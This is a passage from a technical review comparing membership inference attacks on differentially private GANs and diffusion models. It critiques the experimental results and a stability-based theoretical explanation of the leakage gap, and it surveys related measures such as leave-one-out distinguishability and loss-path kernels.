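| ∞ | GAN, fixed schedule | 0.49 | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| ∞ | Diffusion | 0.57 | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| 10 | GAN, fixed schedule | 0.01 | 0.53 | 39.7 |
| 10 | GAN, adaptive schedule | 0.01 | 0.51 | 18.6 |
| 10 | Diffusion | 0.16 | 0.60 | 14.1 |
| 5 | GAN, fixed schedule | 0.01 | 0.50 | 101.8 |
| 5 | GAN, adaptive schedule | 0.01 | 0.49 | 34.1 |
| 5 | Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.55 | 30.2 |
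| 1 | GAN, fixed schedule | 0.02 | 0.49 | 183.2 |
| 1 | GAN, adaptive schedule | 0.01 | 0.48 | 73.2 |
| 1 | Diffusion | 0.10 | 0.52 | 72.9 |

Without differential privacy, both attacks worked well, with almost the same AUC, so the attack on the discriminator can detect membership when the model leaks a lot. Training at ε = 10 removed nearly all of that attack's advantage, but the attack on the diffusion model kept more than a quarter of its advantage. Sebag and colleagues cite *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), which compared models trained without differential privacy and also found that GANs leaked less.

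All the private results are within the limits implied by the (ε, δ) pair alone, and within the tighter limits for Gaussian trade-off curves, which are 0.68, 0.42 and 0.11 at ε = 10, 5 and 1. Between ε = 10 and ε = 1, the diffusion model's measured advantage fell by about a third, while the Gaussian limit fell by more than four fifths.

### Image quality

A generator that captures its training data poorly might leak little of it, and the GANs with the fixed schedule made much worse images than the diffusion models. If image quality alone explained the difference in leakage, a GAN with equally good images should leak about as much as a diffusion model.

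The adaptive GANs allow a test of whether image quality explains the difference in leakage. At ε = 1, the GAN's FID was 73.2 and the diffusion model's was 72.9, but the attack's advantage was 0.01 against the GAN and 0.10 against the diffusion model. At ε = 5, the FIDs were 34.1 and 30.2, and the advantages were 0.01 and 0.14. The adaptive schedule also cut the GAN's FID by more than half at every ε without making the attack any more successful. The diffusion model at ε = 1 had higher measured leakage than the adaptive GAN at ε = 10, even though its images were far worse.

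Differences in image quality, as measured by FID, therefore don't explain the gap. This test is limited, however, because FID measures the quality of the generator's images, while the attack on the GAN used the discriminator. A better generator doesn't necessarily come with a discriminator that has memorised more. FID also compares whole collections of images, so it can miss a few generated images that closely copy training examples.

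### Differences between the attacks

Sebag and colleagues describe both attacks as black-box, meaning the attacker cannot see the target's parameters, gradients or training data, but the attacker still has to submit images and read a score. For a diffusion model, anyone with the published denoiser can do this by adding noise to an image and checking the prediction. For a GAN, the attacker needs the discriminator, which developers normally discard.

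The GAN attack therefore relied on more access than a real attacker would usually have, and it still failed. This extra access would, if anything, make the diffusion model look better by comparison. The experiment did not test an attack on the released generator, which might give a different result. The generator learned from every version of the discriminator during training, so it could in principle retain information that the final discriminator has lost.

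The scores may also differ in quality. A denoising loss can be averaged over many noise levels, which makes it a steadier measure of how well the model fits one image. The logit is a single number from a network trained to separate real images from fakes, so it may also be high for real digits that were not in the training set. Low attack success using logits could mean that the GAN leaks little, or that logits are a poor way to detect what it leaks.

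The difference between the decision rules probably matters less than their names suggest. The shadow models were trained on the other half of the data, not the target's images, so the likelihood ratio attack estimated the two loss distributions from other images. With only one score per image, this attack is not very different from a trained classifier. A fairer test would still apply the same rule and several scores to both models.

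### Differences in training

Sebag and colleagues write that all models shared the same optimisation settings and training budget. But according to their appendix, the GAN's settings come from Bie, Kamath and Zhang, and the diffusion model's come from Dockhorn and colleagues. The appendix lists 300 passes through the data in batches of 128 for the diffusion model, but no noise multiplier for either model. The two runs may therefore have different trade-off curves. If they do, some of the gap comes from the training settings rather than the architecture.

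The diffusion model was also a reduced version, made to train stably on a single graphics processor. It had 32 base channels instead of 128, half as many blocks at each resolution, and batches of 128 images instead of 4,096. Its FID of 14.1 at ε = 10 is much worse than the original's 5.0. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of twelve private image generators, reports an FID of 4.4 for the same diffusion method at ε = 10 and 30.3 for a private GAN. Part of the gap between the reduced model and the original may come from the data, since the target models were trained on less than half of MNIST. A full-size model could leak more because it fits the data better, or less because each image has a smaller share in a large batch, and the small model's results don't show which.

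The experiments also use only one dataset, MNIST, whose images are small, simple and alike, although the paper's abstract refers to "datasets". The attack results appear to come from one target model per setting and have no error bars. Only the FID is averaged, over five training runs according to the text but five generation runs according to the table's caption. If the test groups contained several thousand images each, the choice of images would add an error of only about 0.01 to the advantage. One model per setting is not enough to estimate how much the advantage would vary between target models.

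The gap at ε = 10 appears in both the advantage and the AUC, and it is large enough that small errors wouldn't remove it. The evidence for a gap at ε = 1 is much weaker.

### The result at ε = 1

At ε = 1, the attack on the diffusion model flagged 36% of members and 26% of non-members. Joining the point (0.26, 0.36) to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of the ROC plot with straight lines gives an area of (1 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55, but the reported AUC is 0.52. The actual curve must therefore fall below those lines at other thresholds. The score separated members from non-members fairly well near the chosen threshold and hardly at all elsewhere.

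This mismatch has several possible explanations. Members' and non-members' losses might differ mainly in the middle of the range, in which case a rule based on likelihoods could exploit a difference that ranking by loss would miss. The AUC and the advantage might come from different versions of the score. Or the threshold might have worked well by chance, since the paper doesn't explain how it was chosen. The same mismatch appears at ε = 5, where the threshold implies an AUC of 0.57 but the reported AUC is 0.55, and without differential privacy, where the figures are about 0.79 and 0.75.

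The AUCs at ε = 1 are only slight evidence of leakage. The adaptive GAN's AUC was 0.48 and the diffusion model's was 0.52, while guessing would give 0.5. Both differences from 0.5 may be noise.

The advantage of 0.10 is also suspiciously close to its theoretical limit. At this batch size, 300 passes through the data take tens of thousands of steps, so the Gaussian limit of about 0.11 should roughly apply. The true limit is probably slightly lower, because the accountant that Sebag and colleagues used tends to overstate ε. To come close to the limit, an attacker should need to know all the other training records and see every step of training, but this attacker saw only denoising losses. The result could come from a lucky threshold, a small difference between the members and the held-out images, or code whose real ε is higher than stated.

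The results also do not show that GANs are safer at every threshold. At ε = 1, the attack on the fixed-schedule GAN flagged only 5% of members and 3% of non-members. Of the images it flagged, 62% were members, compared with 58% for the diffusion model. With so few images flagged, the difference may be due to chance, but an attacker who wants to be sure about a few people cares more about the share of flagged images that are members than about the average advantage. Sebag and colleagues did not report true positive rates at a fixed low false positive rate, which would have allowed a proper comparison.

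### Attacks on other private image generators

No one appears to have repeated the comparison between private GANs and private diffusion models on other images. A few papers report attacks on only one of the two, or on other kinds of private image generators.

*Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023), an early study, tested attacks on diffusion models trained on human faces and medical images. Without differential privacy, an attack using losses at low noise levels identified all training members at a false positive rate of 0.01% in the most favourable cases. DP-SGD weakened the attacks but severely damaged the models' usefulness. The paper did not compare the private diffusion models with a private GAN.

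Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, provide the closest thing to independent evidence by applying one attack to many generators. The attacker sees the synthetic images but not the generator, and knows some members and non-members of the training set. For each image being tested, the attack uses a pretrained network to find the most similar synthetic images. A classifier then uses their average similarity to the tested image to predict whether it was a member. Because the attack doesn't need access to the generator, it works the same way for every architecture and avoids comparing an attack that uses logits with one that uses denoising losses.

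Two of the generators used differential privacy. DP-Sinkhorn trains a generator, without a discriminator, to reduce a statistical distance between its images and the real ones. DP-LDM privately retrains the attention layers of Stable Diffusion, a large public diffusion model. The table shows the percentage of members that the attack identified at a false positive rate of 1%. Random guessing would identify 1%.

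| Images | DP-Sinkhorn, ε = 10 | DP-Sinkhorn, ε = 500 | DP-LDM, ε = 10 | DP-LDM, ε = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 3.4 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Skin disease (Fitzpatrick17k) | 3.7 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 10.7 |

At ε = 10, the diffusion model leaked about twice as much as DP-Sinkhorn on faces and skin images, and slightly more on X-rays. For this attack, the choice of generator affected leakage more than a fiftyfold change in ε did. On all three datasets, the diffusion model at ε = 10 leaked more than DP-Sinkhorn at ε = 500, a budget so large that it guarantees almost no privacy.

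The gap may have causes other than architecture. For the faces, Chung and colleagues prompted the diffusion model with captions that another model wrote from the members' own photographs. Using the private images again after training falls outside the guarantee, and it could make the synthetic faces resemble members. The captions can't explain the gap on the skin images, where the prompts were only disease names. Image quality is a stronger alternative explanation there. A classifier trained on DP-Sinkhorn's skin images at ε = 10 was 53% accurate, compared with 71% for one trained on the diffusion model's, and DP-Sinkhorn's images were often incoherent. Quality was an unlikely explanation for the adaptive GANs' results on MNIST because two of the models compared were matched in quality, but these two generators were not.

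The datasets were also small, with 2,000 images at most, so a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to a handful of non-members. Many of the AUCs for faces and skin images are identical to three decimals, which suggests a copying error, so they are of little help. Chung and colleagues did test a GAN, but they trained it without differential privacy. On skin images, the attack identified about 3% of that GAN's members, fewer than for the private diffusion model at ε = 10. They still concluded that diffusion models generally balance privacy and usefulness better, since a generator that leaks somewhat more can be worth choosing if its images are much more useful.

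A second attack in the same paper targeted classifiers trained only on the synthetic images, using their loss on real images to detect membership. For X-rays and the diffusion model at ε = 10, it identified 51% of members (± 14 percentage points) at a false positive rate of 1%. For DP-Sinkhorn the figure was 2%. Anyone who has the synthetic images can train such a classifier, so if the result is right, the diffusion model's images reveal far more than the 3.5% in the table suggests.

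The 51% figure is hard to attribute to private training alone. The same attack identified only 2% of members when the classifier was trained directly on the real X-rays with DP-SGD at ε = 10, but it often identified around 50% or more when the generator was trained without differential privacy. Some information may have reached the synthetic X-rays by a route that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover, but the paper doesn't identify one. The result needs checking before it is used as evidence about architecture.

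Work from 2026 covers a wider range of models and images but does not repeat the comparison. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) trained a GAN, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder on MNIST and two sets of medical images. A variational autoencoder compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them. As the noise in DP-SGD increased, the GAN and the diffusion model kept their quality better than the autoencoder.

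The paper measures privacy by training one model with an image's class in the data and one without it, then estimating how many times more probable the image is under the first. This is not a membership attack. The paper calls the logarithm of this ratio ε, but removing a whole class is a much larger change than removing one record, so this ε can't be compared with the one in a differential privacy guarantee. The paper also compares the models at equal noise levels, which correspond to equal budgets only if the sampling rate and number of steps also match.

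*Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) reports an attack with an AUC of 0.501, equivalent to guessing, on ImageNette, a small collection of ordinary photographs. Several data owners combine summary statistics of their images and add noise. The generator, which doesn't use DP-SGD, draws samples from a Gaussian fitted to the result and turns them into pictures with a public network. An attacker would have to detect one image's contribution to statistics that cover hundreds of images. This makes the low AUC plausible, but the privacy protection reduces accuracy to about 25% at ε = 1.

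Attacks remain rare in this field, partly because some researchers see little need for them. Gong and colleagues chose not to attack any of their twelve generators, reasoning that the privacy guarantee already bounds the leakage and that most auditing methods target classifiers or DP-SGD itself and don't transfer easily to image generators. They did think such tests could catch faulty implementations, and they called for research on auditing image generators. The stated budgets in their benchmark also had to be compared with care, because three of the twelve methods defined neighbouring datasets by replacing an image and most of the others by adding or removing one.

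## The stability explanation of the gap

Sebag and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the difference they measured between private GANs and private diffusion models. It is based on algorithmic stability, or how little a trained model changes when one training record changes. They argue that private training is less stable for a diffusion model than for a GAN, so an attacker can detect more from a diffusion model.

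### Stability and what an attacker can detect

Let D be a dataset of m records, and let D∖i be the same dataset without record i. A training algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every dataset D, every record i and every data point z,

|loss on z after training on D − loss on z after training on D∖i| ≤ β.

Since z can be any point, the limit also applies to the loss on record i itself, where removing that record usually has the largest effect.

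Suppose a model's loss on a patient's scan is 0.30, and would have been 0.31 without that scan in the training data. If losses on different scans range from 0.1 to 0.9 for reasons unrelated to membership, an attacker who sees 0.30 learns almost nothing about whether the scan was in the training data. If the loss without the scan would have been 0.60 instead, the attacker has a much better chance of telling.

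Yeom and colleagues showed exactly how stability relates to attack advantage for one simple attack. The attack assumes that the loss never exceeds B, and it answers "non-member" with probability equal to the record's loss divided by B. Its advantage equals the generalisation gap (the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records) divided by B. This gap equals the average rise in a training record's loss when the model is retrained with a fresh record in its place. That rise measures average instability, so the attack has little advantage against a stable algorithm.

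Other attacks can still succeed against a stable algorithm. Sebag and colleagues cite Yeom and colleagues for the claim that a successful attack implies instability, but Yeom and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can be almost perfectly stable on average and still reveal membership almost perfectly. In their construction, the training algorithm and the attacker share secret keys. The algorithm uses the keys to derive a special input and a matching answer from each training record, and trains the model to return that answer. To test a record, the attacker derives the same pair and checks the model's response. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so its average loss hardly changes. Yeom and colleagues trained image classifiers on this principle and recovered membership with little loss of accuracy. A limit on the attacker's advantage derived from stability therefore has to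 restrict the kind of attack it covers.

### From stability to a limit on advantage

The limit that Sebag and colleagues derive applies to threshold attacks, which compute a score for each record and compare it with a fixed threshold τ. It has three steps:

1. Removing a record changes the loss on any point by at most β.
2. The attacker's score may differ from the loss. If a change in the loss can correspond to at most L_s times as large a change in the score, removing a record changes any score by at most L_s·β.
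3. The removal can change the attacker's answer only for scores within L_s·β of τ. These scores form a band of width 2·L_s·β. Let Q be the highest probability density of the scores, so that any interval contains at most Q times its width. The band then contains at most a share 2·Q·L_s·β of the records.

A non-member is simply a record that the training left out, so the share of answers that can change also limits the difference between the true and false positive rates:

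advantage ≤ 2 · Q · L_s · β.

For a GAN, the score is the discriminator's logit v, and the loss on a real image is log(1 + e^(−v)). This loss is nearly flat when v is large, so a small change in the loss can correspond to a large change in v. If the loss never falls below a, then L_s = e^a/(e^a − 1), which is about 5 for a = 0.22. For a diffusion model, the score is the error in predicting the added noise, averaged over noise levels with equal weight. The training loss multiplies the error at each level by a weight λ, and Sebag and colleagues set L_s to 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest weight.

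The restriction to one fixed threshold matters because an attacker who knew that a particular record would score exactly 0.31 if it were absent could recognise it as a member from any other score, however small β was. A likelihood ratio attack fitted to each record approximates that knowledge.

### The limit for DP-SGD

To estimate β, Sebag and colleagues imagine running DP-SGD twice, once with record i and once without it. Both runs start from the same parameters and use the same batches and the same random noise. A batch of b records contains record i with probability b/m. When it does, clipping ensures that the record changes the average gradient by at most C/b, where C is the clipping length. The expected difference that one step adds is therefore the learning rate α times C/m. Adding up the steps gives the expected distance between the two sets of parameters. Multiplying by L, the most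 that the loss can change per unit of distance, gives

β ≤ (2·L·C/m) · (sum of the learning rates over all steps).

The factor of 2 allows for another record taking the missing one's place in the batch.

For the GAN, L is the most that the logit can change per unit of distance, because the logistic loss never changes faster than the logit. For the diffusion model, let L be the corresponding constant for the denoiser's output, and let B now stand for the largest possible error in the predicted noise. A squared error can change up to 2B times as fast as the prediction, and the loss multiplies it by the weight. This gives

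β ≤ (4·λ̄·L·B·C/m) · (sum of the learning rates over all steps),

where λ̄ is the average weight of the noisy copies of an image. With equal settings, the limit for the diffusion model is 2·λ̄·B times the limit for the GAN.

The weight depends on the noise level s as follows:

λ(s) = 1/s² + 1/s_data².

The papers write the noise level s as σ, which here already stands for the noise multiplier of DP-SGD. The constant s_data is the standard deviation of the data, often set to 0.5. With that value, the weight is 5 at s = 1, 104 at s = 0.1, and about 10,000 at s = 0.01. Sebag and colleagues conclude that the terms with little noise make λ̄ large and the diffusion model unstable. They add that diffusion models usually train for more steps than GAN discriminators.

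An example with invented numbers shows the size of the terms. Both models train on 20,000 records for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so the learning rates add up to 10. Both have C = 1, L = 10 and Q = 1, and the diffusion model also has B = 1, λ̄ = 50 and λ_min = 4.

| | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on β | 2·10·1·10/20,000 = 0.01 | 4·50·10·1·1·10/20,000 = 1 |
| L_s | 5 | 1/4 |
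| Limit on advantage | 0.10 | 0.50 |

### Two upper limits do not make a comparison

Limits of this kind don't establish that β itself is much larger for diffusion models, although Sebag and colleagues infer this from them. In the invented example, the GAN's true advantage could be 0.08 and the diffusion model's 0.02, and both limits would still hold. Proving that diffusion models leak more requires showing that their leakage exceeds some amount and that the leakage of GANs stays below it. A sufficiently tight limit for the GAN could show the second part. If real constants gave the GAN a limit of 0.10, the advantage of 0.16 measured on the diffusion model would establish a gap for those two models. But the paper doesn't give values for L, B, Q or L_s, so no one can tell whether either limit is even below 1.

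β also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying a loss by ten makes β ten times as large, but if the gradients were already long enough to be clipped, the training run and its leakage don't change. The full limit accounts for this because L_s falls by the same factor, but comparing only the β of two models with different losses ignores the difference in scale.

In their final comparison, Sebag and colleagues replace L_s in their theorem with the constant for the training loss, L_D = 2·λ̄·L·B. Since β already contains λ̄, this counts the weight twice. With the invented numbers, this version gives limits of 0.2 for the GAN and 2,000 for the diffusion model, a ratio of 10,000. The theorem as stated gives a ratio of 5.

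### The loss weight

The weight λ enters the argument because Sebag and colleagues go from the parameters to the weighted loss, and then to the unweighted score. The middle step is unnecessary, because the score can change by at most 2·B·L per unit of distance between the two sets of parameters, which doesn't depend on λ. In the invented example, the parameters are at most 0.001 apart, so the diffusion score changes by at most 0.02 and the advantage is at most 0.04. The same direct argument limits the advantage for the GAN to 0.02. The fivefold ratio therefore falls to 2·B, and B depends on the units and the number of pixels.

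The direct argument also avoids a mistake in the published proof's indirect argument. A small change in the weighted loss doesn't guarantee a small change in the unweighted score, because changes at different noise levels can cancel in the weighted loss. Take two noise levels with weights 1 and 4. If the error rises by 4 at the first level and falls by 1 at the second, the weighted loss stays the same while the average unweighted error rises by 1.5. The published proof doesn't account for this because it treats the average of the absolute changes as if it were the absolute value of the average change.

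The real attack may have used weighted errors, since the experimental section describes the same loss formulation for training and for the attack. In that case λ would affect how much the score moves, but only differences in the weights between noise levels could matter. A weight that was equal at all noise levels would cancel out, because scores ten times as large are also spread ten times as widely, which makes Q a tenth as large.

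How uneven the weights are depends on which error they multiply. Sebag and colleagues apply the weight λ to the error in the predicted noise, and the formula for noise multiplicity in the previous section has the same form. The weight comes from *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022), where it multiplies the error in the denoised image. Dockhorn and colleagues, whose private training method Sebag and colleagues built on, also apply it to the error in the denoised image.

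The two errors differ by a factor that depends on the noise level. A noisy image is the clean image plus s times a noise pattern. If the network's estimate of the clean image is off by some amount, the noise it implies is off by that amount divided by s. The squared error in the image is therefore s² times the squared error in the noise, and the weight on the noise error becomes

s²·λ(s) = 1 + s²/s_data².

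| Noise level s | Weight on the image error | Weight on the noise error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,004 | 1.0004 |
| 0.1 | 104 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 4.01 | 401 |

The table uses s_data = 0.5. When written for noise prediction, the weight approaches 1 as the noise becomes small and grows only at high noise. The stability explanation requires the opposite. Karras and colleagues chose λ to balance the noise levels. Their network outputs a mixture of the image and the noise, and the effective weight on the error in that output is exactly 1 at every noise level.

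The total weight on each noise level also depends on how often training draws it. Karras and colleagues concentrated training on intermediate levels because they found that little improvement was possible at very low ones. *Evaluating the design space of diffusion-based generative models* (2024) combines the weight with the frequency of each level and describes the resulting total weight on the noise error as "bell-shaped", highest in the middle. With the distribution of noise levels that Karras and colleagues recommend, λ(s) averages about 200, or 50 times its minimum, while the corrected weight averages about 7.5, with a minimum of 1.

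If Sebag and colleagues' code applies λ to the noise error, low noise levels dominate its loss. That would be specific to this implementation, and a reason to repeat the experiment with the usual weighting. Even with that loss, clipping would limit each image's gradient to length C.

### Drift between the two runs

The limit on β depends on the claim that two runs make identical updates whenever the batch doesn't contain the removed record. The claim holds only until the record first appears in a batch. After that, the two models have different parameters, so the same image can produce different gradients in each.

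*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015), a standard analysis of the stability of stochastic gradient descent, points out this problem at the start of its proof and solves it for convex losses, which have a single valley. For these losses, an update on a shared record never moves the two models further apart if the learning rate is small enough. The resulting limit on β has the same form as the one for DP-SGD, proportional to the sum of the learning rates and inversely proportional to the number of records.

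The losses of neural networks are not convex, so each step can multiply the distance between the models by up to 1 + α·κ, where κ measures how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move. Hardt and colleagues still get a useful result, but only if the learning rate at step t is at most a constant divided by t. A run then probably takes many steps before it uses the differing record, and by then the steps are small. The diffusion model in the MNIST experiment had a constant learning rate of 0.0003.

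*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the missing growth could matter. For gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, its limit on the distance grows in proportion to the training time for convex losses and exponentially for others. With κ = 1 and a training time of 10, which corresponds to learning rates that add up to 10, the limit for non-convex losses is about 2,200 times the limit for convex ones. Clipping limits the distance to 2C times the sum of the learning rates, because the two average gradients can never differ by more than 2C. However, this limit no longer falls as the dataset grows, and for the invented example it is 20 instead of 0.001.

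These are worst cases, and real training runs may drift apart far less. Still, these cases mean that the limit Sebag and colleagues state for DP-SGD is unproven for the networks they used.

The step from the limit on β to the limit on advantage has a smaller problem. The DP-SGD argument limits the expected change in the loss, but the theorem needs a limit that holds for every record in every run. A standard inequality can connect the two, since a quantity with a small average can rarely be large. It replaces 2·Q·L_s·β with 2·√(Q·L_s·β), which is a much weaker limit when Q·L_s·β is small. In the invented example, the limit rises from 0.10 to 0.45 for the GAN, and from 0.50 to 1 for the diffusion model, where it rules out nothing.

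### The missing noise

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to limit its influence, then adds random noise to hide the influence that remains. The stability argument uses the same noise in both runs, so the noise cancels when one run is subtracted from the other. This is a valid way to prove an upper bound, but the bound doesn't include the noise multiplier σ, so it doesn't account for the protection the noise provides.

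The limit therefore can't explain why leakage falls as ε falls. Sebag and colleagues used the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes for the diffusion model at every privacy level. If the clipping length was also the same, their limit is identical at ε = 10, 5 and 1, even though the measured advantage fell by about a third. The limit also rises with the number of training steps. Under privacy accounting, a developer who trains for longer at a fixed ε has to add more noise, but the limit doesn't include that noise.

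An appendix to the paper covers the case of two runs with independent noise. The noise then also moves the two models apart, which adds a term proportional to α·σ·√T, where T is the number of steps. This term grows with σ, so a more private model would look less stable when stability is measured by the distance between models. However, more noise makes it harder for an attacker to attribute any difference to one record. Privacy depends on the size of a record's influence relative to the noise, which is what μ measures in Gaussian differential privacy.

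### What survives of the explanation

The theorem for threshold attacks holds for any model whose scores satisfy its assumptions. If removing a record can move the scores only slightly and the scores aren't tightly bunched, no fixed threshold separates members from non-members well. Some quantities in the argument, such as how strongly the score responds to the parameters and how widely the scores spread, could differ between architectures without affecting ε. However, the argument does not support the claim that λ makes private diffusion models leak more, and it does not prove the gap.

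Measurements could replace some of the assumptions. The comparison uses one value of L for both networks, although a discriminator outputs a single number and a denoiser outputs one for every pixel. When Dockhorn and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to a simple two-dimensional distribution, the denoiser was smoother than the GAN's generator. They measured the response to changes in the input, not in the parameters, and the attack on the GAN used the discriminator, so this result doesn't show whether L differs between the two networks, but it does suggest that the assumption of equal smoothness needs checking.

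The cause of the gap measured on MNIST is therefore still not established. Differences in the noise multiplier and the number of steps, or in how well each score detects membership, are at least as plausible an explanation as a difference in stability.

### Differential privacy as a stability condition

Differential privacy is a stronger form of stability than uniform stability because it limits changes in the probability distribution of the trained model, while uniform stability limits only changes in its loss. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, removing a record can't change the expected loss on any point by more than the greatest attack advantage, which is a point on the privacy profile. This limit tightens as the noise increases, and it is the same for a GAN and a diffusion model with the same privacy profile.

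Stability of the loss doesn't imply differential privacy. Suppose a company publishes the exact average salary of its 1,000 employees. Removing one employee hardly changes the average, so the calculation is stable. But anyone who knows the other 999 salaries can work out the last one from the published figure. To make the average private, the company would have to add noise that is large compared with one person's effect on it.

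A measure based on losses or predictions can't replace the differential privacy guarantee, but it can show which records a particular model depends on most and how much of their influence reaches the outputs an attacker can see. The guarantee is the same for every record and every way of using the model. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh et al., 2023) points out that the guarantee doesn't help measure the risk of specific data points and queries.

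### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the easiest of these measures to estimate, because estimating it requires only one trained model and some held-out records. For a classifier with 100% accuracy on its training data and 80% on new data, the simple attack by Yeom and colleagues has an advantage of 0.20. The best attack does at least as well, so the gap gives a lower limit on leakage.

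The spread of the errors can reveal membership too. Yeom and colleagues derived the advantage of an attacker who knows the standard deviation of a model's errors on training records and on new records, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If the standard deviation is twice as large on new records as on training records, the advantage is about 0.32.

A small gap is not evidence of safety. The gap is an average, so a few memorised records among thousands of ordinary ones barely affect it, and the construction with secret keys has almost no gap. For a diffusion model, the largest possible denoising loss can also be far above the typical one, and dividing by it makes the lower limit very small even when a better attack would succeed.

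### Leave-one-out distinguishability

Leave-one-out distinguishability (LOOD) measures how much one training record affects a model's prediction for one query. Training is random, so repeated runs on the same data give a distribution of predictions for any query. Ye and colleagues define LOOD as the statistical distance between the distributions with and without the record in the training data. They mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely a prediction is under one distribution than under the other.

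This measure is closer to differential privacy than uniform stability is, because it compares distributions and so takes randomness into account. Unlike differential privacy, it applies to a particular dataset and set of queries instead of the worst case, and to an attacker who sees only the predictions. In that setting, the attacker's advantage is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 allows an advantage of at most 0.10.

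Estimating LOOD by brute force means training many models with and without each record. Ye and colleagues avoid this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the predictions for any set of inputs as jointly normal. Very wide neural networks behave like this before training. A formula then gives the mean and variance of each prediction without training a network. In one of their experiments, training the networks took 100 hours on a graphics processor, while the formula took 40 minutes. The formula's results correlated strongly with the success of membership attacks on real networks.

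They also found in experiments that the most revealing query is usually the record itself, and that further queries add almost nothing. This supports the common practice of scoring the record in question. The choice of activation function, the non-linear operation inside a network, also affected leakage. Networks with smooth functions such as GELU leaked more than networks with ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. This is direct evidence that a design choice outside the privacy accounting can change how much a model leaks.

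However, the evidence comes from networks that make predictions. The formula has no terms for the clipping and noise of DP-SGD, and applying it to a generator would require choosing an output to replace the prediction, such as the denoising error. Researchers could use LOOD to investigate the gap between GANs and diffusion models, but it does not yet explain the gap.

### Loss-path kernels

A loss-path kernel follows the influence of each training record through the whole of training. At any moment, a step on record A reduces the loss on record B if the gradients of the two records point in similar directions. The kernel K(A, B) adds up this agreement, measured by the inner product of the two gradients, from the start of training to the end. Chen and colleagues show that under gradient flow with n training records,

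final loss on z = initial loss on z − (1/n) · (sum of K(z, zᵢ) over all training records zᵢ).

If z was in the training data, one of the terms is K(z, z)/n, the part of the reduction due to z itself. The remaining terms are the part due to other records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on 10,000 records lowers the loss on an image by 0.80 and K(z, z) = 500. The image's own contribution is then 0.05, and the other 0.75 came from similar images. For a highly unusual image, the proportions might be reversed, and an attacker could more easily detect that it was in the training data. The split only approximates what would happen without z, because removing a record also changes the path that training takes.

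Distances between parameters can be misleading, because two networks with different parameters may behave almost identically. The kernel instead measures effects on the loss. Chen and colleagues used it to build a bound that closely followed the actual generalisation gap when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends path kernels to training with random batches and to diffusion models, where the kernels separate contributions by noise level. In principle, this separation could be used to test directly whether low noise levels account for most of a record's influence.

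*Quantifying observable privacy in differentially private generative models under black-box access* (*Neurocomputing*, 2026) tries to explain why attackers who see only a private generator's synthetic data achieve much less than the worst-case guarantee allows. DP-SGD limits each record's effect on the model's behaviour, which the paper measures with loss-path kernels. The generator then turns its latent input, a list of random numbers, into each output. When the list is long, the attacker's evidence is approximately normal, so a Gaussian curve can describe the trade-off between the two kinds of error. This gives an effective signal strength, similar in role to μ, with an allowance for the approximation error.

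According to this analysis, membership becomes harder to detect as the dataset and the effective number of latent dimensions grow. Repeated releases make detection easier, but less than in proportion to the number of releases. The paper reports that simulations and attacks agree with these trends. The result does not change the formal (ε, δ) guarantee, and the paper offers it as a tool for auditing models after training.

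The effect of dataset size is plausible, because each record's contribution in the kernel formula has a factor of 1/n, but it is weak evidence of protection. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) notes that publishing n real records, chosen at random from m, satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = n/m. The attacker's advantage against any given record falls as m grows, even though everyone whose record is released is completely exposed.

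Under the composition rule for μ, leakage would grow slowly over repeated releases if each sample carried a small, independent Gaussian signal. Post-processing also limits the total leakage when all samples come from a single private model, but not when each release comes from a new model trained on the same data.

The claim about latent dimensions depends most on the Gaussian approximation. A generator that rarely reproduces a training image gives the attacker either no evidence or overwhelming evidence, a pattern that a small shift in a normal distribution does not describe well. Allowing one percentage point of error for the approximation would make little difference to the average advantage, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it could exceed the true positive rate that the bound is meant to limit.

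The effect of latent dimensions also does not explain the gap between GANs and diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from one random number per pixel, 784 for an MNIST digit, and GANs usually start from far fewer. If leakage depended on the raw count, samples from the diffusion model should leak less. This does not contradict the paper, which refers to an effective dimension that may be much smaller than the raw count. The attacks on MNIST also used discriminator logits and denoising errors, which an attacker with only synthetic images would not have.

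## Network traffic and tabular data generators

On MNIST, attacks worked better against private diffusion models than against private GANs, but a 2026 study of network traffic found the opposite. *Understanding Privacy and Quality Tradeoffs in Synthetic Network Data*, by Chu, MacMillan and colleagues, tested attacks on three traffic generators at ε from 0.1 to 4. The attack on the GAN stayed strong even at ε = 0.1, while the attack on the diffusion model never did better than guessing. Neither result is good evidence about architecture, because the GAN's figures are incompatible with its stated guarantee and the attack on the diffusion model failed even without differential privacy.

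### The traffic experiment

Recorded network traffic can reveal addresses and business relationships, so companies are reluctant to share it, and synthetic traffic is a possible substitute. All three generators learn from traces, which are recordings of the packets that devices exchange, but they represent a trace differently:

- NetShare, a GAN, treats packet properties such as addresses, ports and lengths as columns of a table that change over time.
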